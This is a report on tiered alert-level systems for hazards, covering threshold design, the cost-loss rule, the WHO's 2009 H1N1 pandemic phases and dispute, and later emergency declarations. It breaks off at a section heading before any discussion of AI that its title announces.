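# Tiered alert-level systems for global risks: how they worked, how they fared, and whether they suit the loss of human influence to AI

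## What is a tiered alert system and what is it for?

A tiered alert system is a public scale with a few ordered levels, labeled with colors, numbers or short words. The body that runs the scale chooses a level to tell people how serious a danger is or what they should do about it. Weather services use such scales for storms and floods, and volcano observatories use them for eruptions. A few have become famous outside their field: the pandemic phases of the World Health Organization (WHO); the color-coded terror alerts that the United States introduced in 2002; the Doomsday Clock, on which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists shows how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe; the "burning embers" diagrams, in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses color to show the risks of warming; the weekly map of the US Drought Monitor; and the alert levels that many governments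 adopted during COVID-19.

These scales are not standardized. *Alert and Warning Frameworks in the Context of Early Warning Systems* (Villagrán de León, Pruessner and Breedlove, 2013) reviewed more than 150 of them, mostly for natural hazards. Most had three or four levels, though the number ranged from one to seven, and traffic-light colors were the most common labels. The meaning of a given color varied between countries, and between hazards within the same country.

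The scale is also only the visible part of a larger warning system. *Early warning system*, a page from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines such a system as having four elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of warnings by an official source, and preparedness to respond. A failure in one can make the whole system fail. For example, a very good scale can still protect nobody if the people who see the alert level have no plan for responding to it.

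### The parts

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes an invented town on a river that sometimes floods. The danger is flooding, and the indicator, the measured quantity that decides the alert level, is the height of the river. A threshold is the value or condition at which the level changes, and here each threshold combines a height with a probability. The forecaster issues a Yellow Warning when the chance of the river passing 3 meters reaches 50%, an Orange Warning when the chance of passing 4 meters reaches 25%, and a Red Warning when the chance of passing 6 meters reaches 20%. If more than one applies, the forecaster issues the highest.

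Each level has an action attached. At yellow the town puts up detour signs around a low causeway, at orange it closes the primary school, and at red it evacuates people the water would cut off. A trigger is an action, payment or contract that takes effect when a level is reached. The forecasting service decides the level. A de-escalation rule is a stated condition or expiry date on which the level comes down. This system doesn't need a separate one, because the forecaster works out the level afresh from each forecast and it drops as soon as the probabilities do.

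Real systems are less complete. Guatemala's disaster agency had one of the fuller sets of actions that Villagrán de León and colleagues describe. At yellow, its staff were to check equipment and alert the radio network; at orange, to mobilize response teams, coordinate shelters and begin voluntary evacuation; and at red, to fully open the national emergency operations center. Nearly all of these tasks fell to officials. An alert level can be useful even if most of the public never hears of it, provided somebody's duties change when the level does.

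Designers have been most careless about how alerts are lowered or ended. Only a few of the reviewed frameworks had an "all clear", and Villagrán de León and colleagues recommended one for every system. Tsunami warnings clearly need one because the waves come in sets, and people who return to the beach after one wave may be caught by the next. The need is less clear for terrorism. The UK government's *Terrorism and national emergencies* page states that the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre and the Security Service (MI5) set the national threat level, and that levels "do not have an expiry date".

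### Four things a level can mean

Two agencies can both announce "orange" and be talking about different things. A level may express any of the following:

- Likelihood. The five terrorism levels in ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) run from "low", an attack is highly unlikely, to "critical", an attack is highly likely in the near future. They carry no information about how many people an attack might kill.
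- Severity. The German Weather Service has four levels that correspond to the strength of the hazard.
- Spread or stage. Influenza scales typically climb as cases move from single individuals to communities and then to whole countries. A virus can reach the top of such a scale while most patients recover in a week.
- The response required. Australia's warning system matches each level to what the community should do to stay safe.

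Alerts can mislead when the issuer means one of these and the audience understands another. People tend to read the top level of any scale as "very bad". If it meant "very widespread", they will feel misled when the danger turns out to be mild, even though the level was correct by the scale's own definition. Some scales also include other factors. Many storm warnings rise as impact approaches, and by the time of the 2013 review, European weather services had begun to limit red to once or twice a year, so red partly indicates that an event is rare.

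One remedy is to report each meaning separately. Britain rates the likelihood of an attack on five threat levels and sets protective security by three response levels, which ProtectUK's *Threat Levels* lists as normal, heightened and exceptional. The Common Alerting Protocol, a format agencies use to exchange warnings by computer, goes further, with separate fields for urgency, severity and certainty. The World Meteorological Organization's guide *CAP Alert Elements* defines each value; "likely", for example, means a probability of at least 50%.

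The other remedy is to combine the meanings by a rule that everyone can inspect. The UK Met Office pioneered a grid for weather warnings, with impact along one side and likelihood along the other, in which the color of each cell gives the warning level. Such grids can have flaws that are easy to miss. Taggart and Wilke imagine a grid in which a 10% chance of any one category of rainfall is enough for a Yellow Warning. A day with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain gets no warning, although its chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. A less dangerous day, with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, gets a Yellow Warning. They fix this by nesting the categories, so that the forecaster estimates the chance of "moderate or worse" and then of "severe or worse".

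### Declaring a change, or placing a condition

Scales also differ in the kind of claim they express. On a declaring scale, officials announce a change, such as the start of a pandemic or a rise in the terror threat. The announcement is itself an event, and people expect to behave differently afterwards. On a placing scale, the issuer places a continuing condition along a range. A drought map puts a county in a category this week and may well keep it there next week. The IPCC's colors show how risk grows with temperature, without anyone announcing an alarm on a particular date.

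Even for a danger that can arrive quickly, an alert level can describe the present instead of forecasting. A volcano can erupt with little notice, but the New Zealand monitoring service GeoNet uses its six volcanic levels, from 0 to 5, to describe each volcano's current status. Papale gives one reason for this approach in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, arguing that volcano scales in general imply an ability to predict that scientists' knowledge of the volcano does not support. An agency that reports only current status promises less, though emergency managers may then want the forecast it has declined to give.

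Still, several of the famous scales, including the pandemic phases, the American terror colors and the COVID-19 levels, were built for fast dangers, on the assumption that a threat arrives, gets worse and goes away. The same assumption is common in the literature on warnings. Villagrán de León and colleagues divide a hazardous event into embryonic, growth, mature and decaying stages, and argue that the time between the embryonic and mature stages determines how many alert levels are practical. A tornado or an earthquake leaves time for one level, while a hurricane, visible for days, leaves time for several.

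By that logic, a slow-moving risk, one that builds over years with no single event marking its arrival, can have any number of levels, but it has no ending. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, the security writer Schneier compares hurricane warnings with the terror colors. A hurricane is short, people can see when it is over, and they tend to feel that boarding up the windows was worthwhile even if the storm missed them. California, by contrast, expects a huge earthquake some time in the next 200 years, and nobody can stay on alert that long. His comparison rests on common sense and has no survey behind it, but it identifies a requirement of declaring scales, which is that people pay unusual attention for a limited time. A placing scale can stay in use for decades because it requires much less attention. The Doomsday Clock is an awkward hybrid because its subject is a standing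 danger but its keepers announce each new setting as news.

### When a measure is worth its cost

Why have levels at all, when a forecaster could simply publish a probability? The best answer comes from a piece of decision theory called the cost-loss rule, which *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on weather forecasting, traces back to work by Ångström in 1922. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give a plain version. Somebody stands to suffer a loss L if a bad event happens, and can prevent that loss by paying a cost C beforehand. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, while acting costs C whatever happens. Acting is therefore the better choice when pL is greater than C, or

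p > C / L.

If protection costs a tenth of the loss, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of that loss is above 10%. The loss can include human suffering, but it must be expressed as a number. If a measure prevents only part of the damage, only that part counts as the loss.

Suppose a town faces a possible flood and can take any of three measures. Moving the archive upstairs costs 1, sandbagging the electricity substation costs 10, and shutting the factory and hauling away its machines costs 30. Each would avert a separate loss of 50. (If all three protected the same building, the cheapest would make the others pointless.) A measure is worth taking when the probability of a flood is higher than the measure's cost divided by the loss it would avert, which is 2% for the archive, 20% for the substation and 60% for the factory.

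| Chance of flood | Average loss that each measure averts | Worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | nothing |
| 5% | 2.5 | archive |
| 30% | 15 | archive, substation |
| 70% | 35 | archive, substation, factory |

A forecast of 25% and a forecast of 55% lead to the same two measures, so the town can treat that whole range as one level. Three thresholds make four levels. A fifth level with no further measure attached would not change what anyone does. A single all-or-nothing alarm would be worse than four levels, because the town would have to take all three measures or none. At a 30% chance of a flood, protecting the archive and the substation averts an average loss of 30 at a cost of 11, a gain of 19. Adding the factory raises the averted loss to 45 and the cost to 41, which reduces the gain to 4. Levels therefore make sense when each one adds a more expensive action than the last. The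 rule also explains why a sensible town moves its archive many times for floods that never come.

For the river town described earlier, Taggart and Wilke use a different method to set the thresholds. They have residents compare a miss (a danger that arrives while the level is still low) with a false alarm (a raised level for a danger that does not come), then divide the harm from a false alarm by the combined harm from a false alarm and a miss. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is three times as bad, it is 25%, and if four times as bad, 20%. This method gives the same threshold as the C/L rule. A false alarm wastes C, while a miss loses L when spending C would have been enough, an excess of L − C, and C divided by C + (L − C) is C/L.

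In the river town, though, the probability thresholds fall as the alert levels rise, whereas in the archive example they increase. This is because the river town's higher levels refer to deeper floods, which do more harm if the forecaster misses them, while the archive's higher levels call for more expensive measures against the same flood. If the river has a 40% chance of passing 3 meters and a 22% chance of passing 6, the forecaster goes straight to red even though the condition for yellow has not been met. Anyone who expects a scale to climb one step at a time will think this is a mistake.

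The rule has two limits. The first is that people have different ratios of cost to loss, so one public scale cannot suit everyone. A hospital that ought to act at a probability of 5% gets little help from a level that changes at 20%. Palmer and Richardson compared two kinds of forecast for summer rain in Europe in 2014. A single best-guess forecast was no more useful than long-run averages to users whose ratio was very low or very high. Probabilities from an ensemble, a set of many runs of the model, helped a much wider range of users. A set of alert levels falls between the two because it keeps only some of the probability information. The second and more serious limit is that the rule needs a probability. Weather services get theirs from ensembles and can check them against thousands of past days. Nobody has a comparable record for terrorist attacks or the collapse of institutions, so for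 these risks C/L is better used as a prompt to ask which action to take, at what cost and against which loss, than as a calculation.

### Five tests

Five questions can be put to any scale, whatever its subject.

Checking whether an alert level tracked the danger requires thresholds clear enough to show when a level was wrong. Taggart and Wilke point out that when the categories are vague, two forecasters with identical assessments can issue different levels, and nobody can check afterwards who was right. Checking is even harder for slow-moving risks, since there may be no event to compare with the level.

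In their 1990 review of public warnings, which Villagrán de León and colleagues rely on, Mileti and Sorensen describe a sequence in which people receive a warning, understand it, believe it, and then conclude that it applies to them. A warning can fail at any of these steps.

One test of an alert system is whether anyone acted on its warnings, including officials, firms and insurers as well as the public. The WMO holds that a warning system is effective only when people act on its warnings.

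An alert scale needs a bottom level that it can return to. If forecasters applied the Met Office's published grid literally, Britain would always be under a Yellow Warning, because severe weather is always at least "unlikely". In practice, they warn only when the likelihood reaches some minimum.

One test of an alert system is whether its issuer keeps its credibility. Agencies earn credibility with accurate forecasts and can lose it through false alarms. On several occasions, people have ignored warnings because they did not trust the institution that issued them.

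## What happened when the WHO declared a pandemic in 2009?

On 25 April 2009 the WHO posted a revised six-phase scale for influenza pandemics on its website and began using it the same day, when it declared an international emergency over a new influenza virus in Mexico and the United States. Seven weeks later it moved to phase 6, the highest, which meant a pandemic was under way. Most patients recovered within a week without treatment, and critics in Europe accused the WHO of changing the meaning of "pandemic" so that it could declare one.

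The fullest account is the WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of an outside review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine. Some caution is warranted because the WHO appointed the committee, but its members had free access to internal documents and heard testimony in sessions open to the press.

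### The six phases

Each phase had a criterion that an epidemiologist could check.

| Phase | Criterion | WHO's estimate of the chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No reports of an animal influenza virus infecting people | Uncertain |
| 2 | An animal influenza virus has infected people | Uncertain |
| 3 | Scattered cases or small clusters in people, but too little spread between people to sustain outbreaks in a community | Uncertain |
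| 4 | Verified spread between people, enough to sustain community outbreaks | Medium to high |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region | High to certain |
| 6 | The same, plus sustained community outbreaks in at least one country of another WHO region | Pandemic in progress |

Every criterion concerned where the virus was and how it passed between people, not how sick it made them. Spread in three countries was enough for phase 6 if two were in one of the WHO's six regions and the third was in another. Avian influenza H5N1 killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, but it met the criterion only for phase 3 because it rarely passed from one person to another.

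The six phases also called for only three sets of actions. In phases 1 to 3, governments were to write and rehearse their plans. Phase 4 called for rapid containment, an attempt to stop the outbreak at its source within three weeks at most, using antiviral drugs, isolation and quarantine. In phases 5 and 6, affected countries were to carry out their national plans and the rest were to get ready. Moving from phase 5 to phase 6 therefore required nothing new of any government, at least under the WHO's own guidance.

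Two earlier versions had tied severity more closely to the phases. Under the 1999 plan, the WHO would declare a pandemic when a new virus subtype had caused several outbreaks in one country and spread to others, and the pattern of disease suggested that serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population. The 2005 plan listed severity among the factors officials could weigh when choosing between phases 3, 4 and 5, though phase 6 meant only increased and sustained transmission in the general population. The 2009 version removed severity from the phases and required the WHO to assess it separately, as early as possible. Work on this revision began in November 2007, and the WHO released a draft for public comment in late 2008, months before anyone had detected the new virus.

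### From phase 3 to phase 6, and back

Mexican officials recorded small outbreaks of flu-like illness in February and March 2009. In La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people, 444 had fallen ill by 6 April. Mexican experts worried about the rising number of cases and about severe disease in young and previously healthy people. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that the virus from Mexican patients was genetically identical to the virus from two children in southern California, both of whom had recovered.

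Two days later Margaret Chan, the WHO's Director-General, declared the first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under the current International Health Regulations (IHR), which took effect in 2007 and bind 194 countries. This formal emergency is separate from the pandemic phases and has no levels. It can cover chemical or radiological events as well as infections, and it comes with temporary recommendations to governments, which lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The Director-General must consult an Emergency Committee of outside experts before declaring a PHEIC. The committee agreed by teleconference that the outbreak was an emergency, but advised Chan to leave the phase at 3 until it had better data.

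The Emergency Committee advised phase 4 on 27 April, by which time Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom had confirmed cases. The distinctive action of phase 4 was containment, but the WHO ruled it out the same night it announced the phase because the virus had already spread too far. Phase 5 followed on 29 April, with 148 confirmed cases in nine countries. WHO Director-General Margaret Chan made that decision after a call with only the committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur, a shortcut that the WHO review committee later criticized.

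The last step, to phase 6, took six weeks. By 18 May, Japan had reported 129 confirmed cases, and Spain and the United Kingdom just over 100 each. The virus had therefore reached other regions, but it was not necessarily spreading freely there. At the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, several governments pleaded with the WHO not to declare phase 6 without good evidence of sustained transmission in more countries. John Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee, told the review that the step had "a number of ramifications" and that his colleagues wanted to be absolutely certain first. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. Two days later, the Emergency Committee unanimously advised phase 6, and Chan declared it.

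The WHO stayed at phase 6 for fourteen months. Its guidance called for a post-peak period once influenza activity in most countries with adequate surveillance had fallen below its peak, and a post-pandemic period once activity had returned to seasonal levels. But a pandemic virus usually becomes a seasonal one, at different times in different places, and the review committee concluded that recognizing the change was a matter of judgment. In early June 2010 the Emergency Committee thought the most intense period had probably passed in many parts of the world, but still advised Chan to wait. She ended both phase 6 and the PHEIC on 10 August 2010.

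### What phase 6 set off

Phase 6 had practical effects because governments and companies had tied arrangements to it, most importantly vaccine contracts. Under an advance-purchase agreement, a government reserves pandemic vaccine from a manufacturer before a pandemic begins. Some of these agreements took effect when the WHO declared phase 6.

Having them made sense because influenza vaccine takes months to make and the world's factories couldn't supply everybody. Laboratories had a first candidate vaccine virus ready on 27 May, and manufacturers in China, Hungary and Australia had the first finished doses in late September, 20 weeks after scientists isolated the virus. Governments had to place their orders in the middle of 2009, while severity was still very uncertain. A government that waited to learn how bad the virus was would have received vaccine later than those that had already ordered.

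The weakness of contracts that took effect at phase 6 was that they committed governments to large vaccine purchases without accounting for the pandemic's severity. The cost-loss rule needs both a probability and the size of the loss that the vaccine would prevent. Phase 6 was good evidence that the virus would arrive, which pushed the probability close to 1, but it gave no information about the loss, which varies enormously between pandemics. The 1918–19 pandemic killed an estimated 20 to 50 million people, while those of 1957 and 1968 killed between 1 and 4 million each.

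The contracts also affected who got vaccine first. When the WHO surveyed manufacturers in May and June, many had already committed so much of their output to high-income countries that they could sell little to United Nations agencies in 2009. GlaxoSmithKline and Sanofi Pasteur promised to donate 150 million doses, but the legal work was slow, and GlaxoSmithKline didn't sign its agreement until 9 November. The United States agreed to donate from its own stocks on 16 December, France on 15 January 2010 and the United Kingdom on 28 May, ten weeks before the pandemic officially ended. In all, 78 million doses went to 77 countries. According to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, a 2014 article from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease center, Fineberg considered the slow distribution the biggest operational shortcoming of the response, because most doses arrived long after they would have done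 the most good.

Some countries had vaccine left over. Planners had expected each person to need two doses, but testing showed that one was enough in most situations. The public in several countries had also lost interest by the time supplies were plentiful.

The other set of triggers was in national plans. An internal WHO review of 119 national plans from before the pandemic found that 68% followed the WHO's phases and only about half had their own triggers. Some governments acted on the global phase even though they had no cases. The United Kingdom instead activated its plan when Scotland confirmed its first cases on 27 April, without waiting for the WHO. Countries affected early complained that the phases came too late, while those affected later complained that they came too soon. Both were probably right, because a single global level can't be well timed for every country.

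The move to phase 6 also led the WHO, surprisingly, to hand pandemic work back to its ordinary departments and end its regular press conferences on the pandemic. The review committee called the cut in communication "ill-advised", which seems right, since the public had just heard the most alarming word on the scale.

### No adequate measure of severity

WHO officials knew that people might misread the phases. On 9 June Keiji Fukuda, the assistant director-general in charge of health security, told reporters that phase 6 would mean the virus was spreading more widely, not that more people were getting seriously ill. When Chan announced the pandemic two days later, she described its severity as moderate. Neither statement, heard in full, suggested that the WHO was predicting a pandemic like that of 1918.

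The WHO had no separate scale for severity. The United States already had one, the Pandemic Severity Index, whose five categories depended on measures such as the share of sick people who die, from below 0.1% in the lowest category to above 2% in the highest. A WHO consultation considered something similar in April 2008, but experts there objected that severity would differ between countries and change over time, and that early data would be poor. The WHO decided against a fixed index. Its published guidance instead used three terms, mild, intermediate and severe, which officials were to apply by judgment.

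The WHO also had trouble finding words for the pandemic's severity. In regional teleconferences on 1 June, participants disliked "mild" and discussed "moderate, aggravated, severe" as an alternative, a scale whose lowest level already sounds serious. Ten days later the WHO chose "moderate" because most people recovered without medical care, severe illness was at about the level of an ordinary influenza season, and most hospitals were coping. These reasons were sensible, but the WHO had no definition of "moderate" to check them against. Its staff also used "mild" and "moderate" to describe both individual patients' illness and the pandemic as a whole.

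Even with better definitions, governments would have lacked the data to judge how severe the disease was. Mexico, like some other countries hit early, hospitalized every case at first to slow the spread, so its hospitalization rate reflected policy as well as disease. A study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico found that 58 became critically ill and that 41% of those 58 died. The WHO review committee rightly cites these figures as a reason for alarm at the time. But a study of hospital patients cannot show how many infected people recovered at home, which was the number governments most needed.

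The committee judged the phase structure "needlessly complex", with more stages than distinct responses, and proposed three phases instead (baseline, alert and pandemic). It noted that governments had used the phases for planning, for describing the global situation and for triggering action, and advised the WHO to separate these uses. Under its recommendations, spread would remain the only test of a pandemic, and the WHO would measure severity separately, using a "basket of indicators" such as hospitalization rates, deaths, vulnerable groups and the strain on health systems. The WHO would define "mild", "moderate" and "severe" in numbers, state the uncertainty of each estimate, and practice measuring severity in every influenza epidemic so that it had a working method when the next pandemic came. The WHO later revised its phases.

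### The dispute over the definition

For more than six years, the WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness had described an influenza pandemic as causing epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, after a question from a CNN reporter, the WHO deleted the phrase without posting a notice of the change. Five weeks later it declared a pandemic. In June 2010 the Council of Europe published a report that treated the deletion as evidence that the WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic and could now declare one without showing that the virus caused severe disease.

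The WHO replied that the deleted phrase had never been part of its formal definition, that it had never sent the phrase to member states, and that the phrase had merely been in a document on its website "for some months". Doshi, in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, accepts only part of this defense. He agrees that the phrase played no role in the decision, because the WHO relied on the criterion for phase 6. But the phrase had been at the top of the page since early 2003, and it matched the descriptions in the WHO's policy documents. One from 2005 included the statement that "large numbers of deaths will occur". Doshi concludes that the WHO could not have changed its definition of pandemic influenza, because in ten years of issuing guidelines it had never written one. It had defined the phases and described what a pandemic would be like, and it had let the public take the descriptions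 for definitions, as a WHO communications officer admitted.

The WHO review committee came to a similar view after examining the 1999, 2005 and 2009 plans. It found no explicit definition of a pandemic in any of them, so the WHO could reasonably claim not to have changed one. It also found that only the 2009 plan clearly separated a pandemic from its severity. The WHO had invited suspicion of a "surreptitious shift" by altering the page silently and then being reluctant to admit its part in the confusion.

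One change unrelated to severity did affect the outcome. Doshi cites another author, Gross, who argues that the 2009 virus would not have counted as a pandemic virus under the 2005 plan, because that plan required a new subtype and H1N1 viruses had circulated among people for decades. The 2009 plan required only a new "reassortant", a virus with a fresh mixture of genes from existing ones. WHO officials defended their criteria as clearly defined and "hard to bend", but the WHO had rewritten them in April 2009, only two months before it declared the pandemic. The revision was long under way by then, so the timing is poor evidence of a plot, but the change does show that whether an outbreak counts as a pandemic depends partly on which edition of the guidelines is in force.

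The dispute over wording reflects a real disagreement about what "pandemic" should mean. Doshi argues that the word has to imply severity, because governments wrote separate pandemic plans on the assumption that a pandemic needs a different response from seasonal influenza. Those plans have no purpose if a pandemic can be as mild as an ordinary season. The review committee preferred to define a pandemic by spread and report severity alongside. This is practical because officials can confirm spread within days or weeks, while severity may take months to establish. But separate reporting only helps if governments also rewrite their plans and contracts to depend on reported severity, since a vaccine order triggered by the word "pandemic" will take effect even when the pandemic is mild.

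### Secrecy and commercial ties

The WHO kept the names of the Emergency Committee's 15 members secret until the pandemic was over. This was its normal practice for expert committees, but many of those meet for a single day, while the Emergency Committee advised for more than fifteen months on decisions worth a great deal of money to vaccine manufacturers. In 2010 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published an investigation by Cohen and Carter into conflicts of interest at the WHO, and the Council of Europe's report criticized the decision to withhold the names. WHO officials answered that they had "numerous safeguards" for handling conflicts of interest.

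The members' names and declarations of interest were published in August 2010. Five members and one adviser had reported potential conflicts of interest, none of which the WHO had judged serious enough for exclusion. Mackenzie defended the secrecy, saying that drug companies, diagnostics companies and governments would otherwise have put the members under enormous pressure. His colleagues were divided. Of the nine people who answered the review's questions, five wanted the names public and four did not. The WHO review committee recommended that in future the WHO publish members' names and relevant relationships when it proposes to appoint them, allow time for public comment, and appoint an ethics officer.

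The committee "found no evidence of malfeasance" on the graver charge, that the WHO had rushed to phase 6 to enrich vaccine makers. Its members had interviewed WHO staff, advisers and company representatives, and heard from the *BMJ*'s editor-in-chief and from Paul Flynn, a British politician and representative at the Council of Europe. They found no attempt by commercial interests to influence the WHO's decisions, and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence of one. The timing is more persuasive than this lack of evidence, because an organization working for the vaccine industry would have wanted to declare phase 6 early, and the WHO held back until the spread was undeniable. Some Emergency Committee members thought it had waited too long, and none thought it had acted too soon.

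That argument is strong for the June 2009 decision but weaker for the years before, when governments were writing the plans and signing the contracts that gave phase 6 its commercial value. Doshi notes that government officials and academic influenza scientists both belonged to a research network on antiviral drugs funded by GlaxoSmithKline and Roche. He gives this as an example of how close they had become to the drug industry, but does not claim that it changed any decision.

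### Was phase 6 an overcall?

By August 2010 laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths. The true number was certainly higher, because many people died without being tested. According to CIDRAP, Fineberg's 2014 commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave a range of 105,700 to 395,600 deaths, which he compared to a relatively mild ordinary flu season. The WHO's estimate for seasonal influenza was 250,000 to 500,000 deaths a year.

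Seasonal influenza kills mostly old people, but in the United States 87% of the deaths in this pandemic were among people under 65. Compared with a typical season, the risk of death was seven times as high for children and twelve times as high for working-age adults. One possible explanation is that older people had some immunity from similar viruses that circulated earlier in the twentieth century. Because the people who died were younger, each death meant more lost years of life on average, and Fineberg judged the total loss of life-years to be greater than in a normal season.

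Whether the WHO overcalled depends on what phase 6 was supposed to mean. If it meant sustained spread in two regions, the declaration was correct and, if anything, late. The virus went on to reach more than 214 countries and territories. It is unfair to call the decision an overcall, but many people did receive an exaggerated message. The WHO is largely to blame for that, because it had spent years describing pandemics as catastrophes and then announced one that was not.

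Ordering vaccines early was a defensible precaution against a severe pandemic. In August 2009, two months after the WHO declared phase 6, a panel of scientific advisers to the US president still considered 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths a possible scenario. The middle and top of that range proved to be about five times too high, but nobody could have known that when the orders were due. But phase 6 was a poor reason to order them, because a virus that hardly anyone needed a vaccine against would also have met the criterion.

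## How did 2009 affect later WHO emergency declarations?

The WHO dropped the six phases in June 2013. Its new influenza guidance, finalized in 2017, has four phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. They describe the average state of the world, don't depend on how many countries or regions are affected, and are designed not to trigger any action. Each government is supposed to act on its own assessment of the risk at home, which addresses the 2009 complaints about timing. But governments can still tie vaccine purchases to the word "pandemic".

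Severity now has its own system, the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment. Countries separately rate how easily the virus spreads, how ill it makes people, and how much strain it puts on health services and society. They compare each with their own past influenza seasons, on a scale that runs up to "extraordinary", and say how confident they are. They also do this in ordinary seasons for practice. The system is close to what the Fineberg committee recommended in 2011, but countries have not yet used it in an influenza pandemic.

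### An emergency with no levels

The WHO's other alarm, the PHEIC, was either on or off until 2025. To qualify under the IHR, an event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. None of these criteria has a numerical threshold. The Director-General decides after weighing information from the affected governments, the Emergency Committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and to international traffic.

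| Emergency | Declared | Known at the time | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Fewer than 100 cases so far that year | Still in force |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 1,711 cases, 932 deaths | March 2016 |
| Birth defects and nerve disorders linked to Zika | 1 February 2016 | About 4,000 suspected cases of microcephaly in Brazil | November 2016 |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | 17 July 2019 | About 2,500 cases, nearly 1,700 deaths | June 2020 |
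| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | About 7,800 confirmed cases, 170 deaths | May 2023 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | Over 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, 5 deaths | May 2023 |
| Mpox, second declaration | 14 August 2024 | Over 15,600 cases and 537 deaths that year, mostly in the DRC | September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), DRC and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | 10 confirmed cases, 246 suspected | Still in force in November 2026 |

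Nobody could work out a threshold from these counts. The polio cases were few, but the world had nearly eradicated the disease and travelers were carrying the virus back into countries that had eliminated it. In 2016 scientists had not yet proved that Zika caused the clusters of microcephaly (babies born with abnormally small heads) and nerve disorders, so the WHO formally declared the emergency over the clusters rather than the virus. Uncertainty about the cause was also part of the reason for declaring an emergency.

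### Did the criticism of 2009 delay the alarm of 2014?

Guinea's Ebola outbreak became public in March 2014. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called it unprecedented within days and out of control in June. Margaret Chan, who had also been the WHO's Director-General in 2009, did not convene an Emergency Committee until August. One popular explanation is that the WHO had been accused of raising a false alarm over influenza and did not want to risk the same accusation again.

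This is plausible, but internal documents suggest other reasons for the delay. In March 2015 the Associated Press published emails and memos showing that senior officials had discussed a declaration in early June, two months before Chan made one. They worried that it would anger the affected governments, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. These worries were about harm to the countries rather than to the WHO's reputation, but officials who were afraid of being mocked again might not have said so in an email.

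The inquiries named several other causes. A WHO-appointed panel led by Barbara Stocking found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration, and pointed to unreliable reports from the field, poor flow of information inside the WHO and difficult negotiations with governments. A second panel, convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said the WHO's culture discouraged open debate about sensitive subjects such as emergency declarations. The WHO had also cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half, from $469 million for 2012–13 to $228 million for 2014–15, and had lost staff whom a prompt declaration would not have brought back.

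The polio declaration also fits the theory poorly. Chan made it in May 2014, three months before the one on Ebola, so she was not opposed to declaring PHEICs in general. That decision was easier, though, because polio eradication was an established campaign and nobody expected the announcement to cause panic. The backlash of 2009 may have added to the WHO's caution, but there is much better evidence for deference to governments and weak capacity as explanations. Criticism of the WHO's 2014 Ebola response probably had a more direct effect on later declarations. Chan declared the Zika-related emergency on the same day that the emergency committee first met.

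### Calls for an intermediate level

Stocking's panel proposed a level below the PHEIC that would alert other countries earlier. The appeal of such a level became clearer during the next large Ebola outbreak in the DRC, when the Emergency Committee declined to recommend a PHEIC in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019.

By the June meeting there were more than 2,000 cases, and the virus had just crossed into Uganda. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019) records that members agreed the outbreak was extraordinary and could spread internationally, but thought that "the ongoing response would not be enhanced by formal Temporary Recommendations". They also debated at length the unintended consequences of a declaration.

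Under the IHR, the test is whether an event might need a coordinated response, but the committee considered whether declaring a PHEIC would help. That is reasonable under the cost-loss rule, since an alarm is not worth raising if it provokes border closures and adds no useful measure. But it means that people can no longer infer from the absence of a PHEIC that the danger is modest. The committee called the outbreak a health emergency for the DRC and the region, and had no formal alert level for a regional emergency. It advised a PHEIC in July, after a case reached Goma, a large city on the border with Rwanda.

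The same difficulty arose with COVID-19. When the committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, China had confirmed more than 500 cases, and members were divided. Several thought it was too early to declare a PHEIC, given that it was "restrictive and binary", and the committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan in 2017, declared a PHEIC on 30 January, after the committee met again and advised him to. An independent panel on the pandemic later concluded that he could have had grounds to declare a week earlier, but it criticized governments more harshly, because most of them waited to see what would happen and made February a "lost month".

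On 11 March 2020, with more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries, Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The word had no legal force. A WHO spokesman had explained in February that the organization no longer used the six phases and had no official category for a pandemic. Yet many people took 11 March for the day the WHO raised the alarm, though it had formally done so six weeks earlier by declaring a PHEIC. The WHO had removed the formal level it attached to the word "pandemic" in 2009, but the word still frightened people and had more effect on the public than the PHEIC.

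Proposals for a middle level became more common afterwards. In 2021, a committee reviewing the IHR suggested a "World Alert and Response Notice" for events that fell short of a PHEIC but needed urgent action. In 2022, the United States proposed an intermediate alert and emergencies that regional directors could declare. A middle level would let a divided committee issue a warning without declaring a full emergency. But the committee might also settle for the warning and delay the full declaration further. The value of a middle level depends on whether governments would act on it, and it is not encouraging that many did little in February 2020, after a full declaration.

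### Overruling the committee

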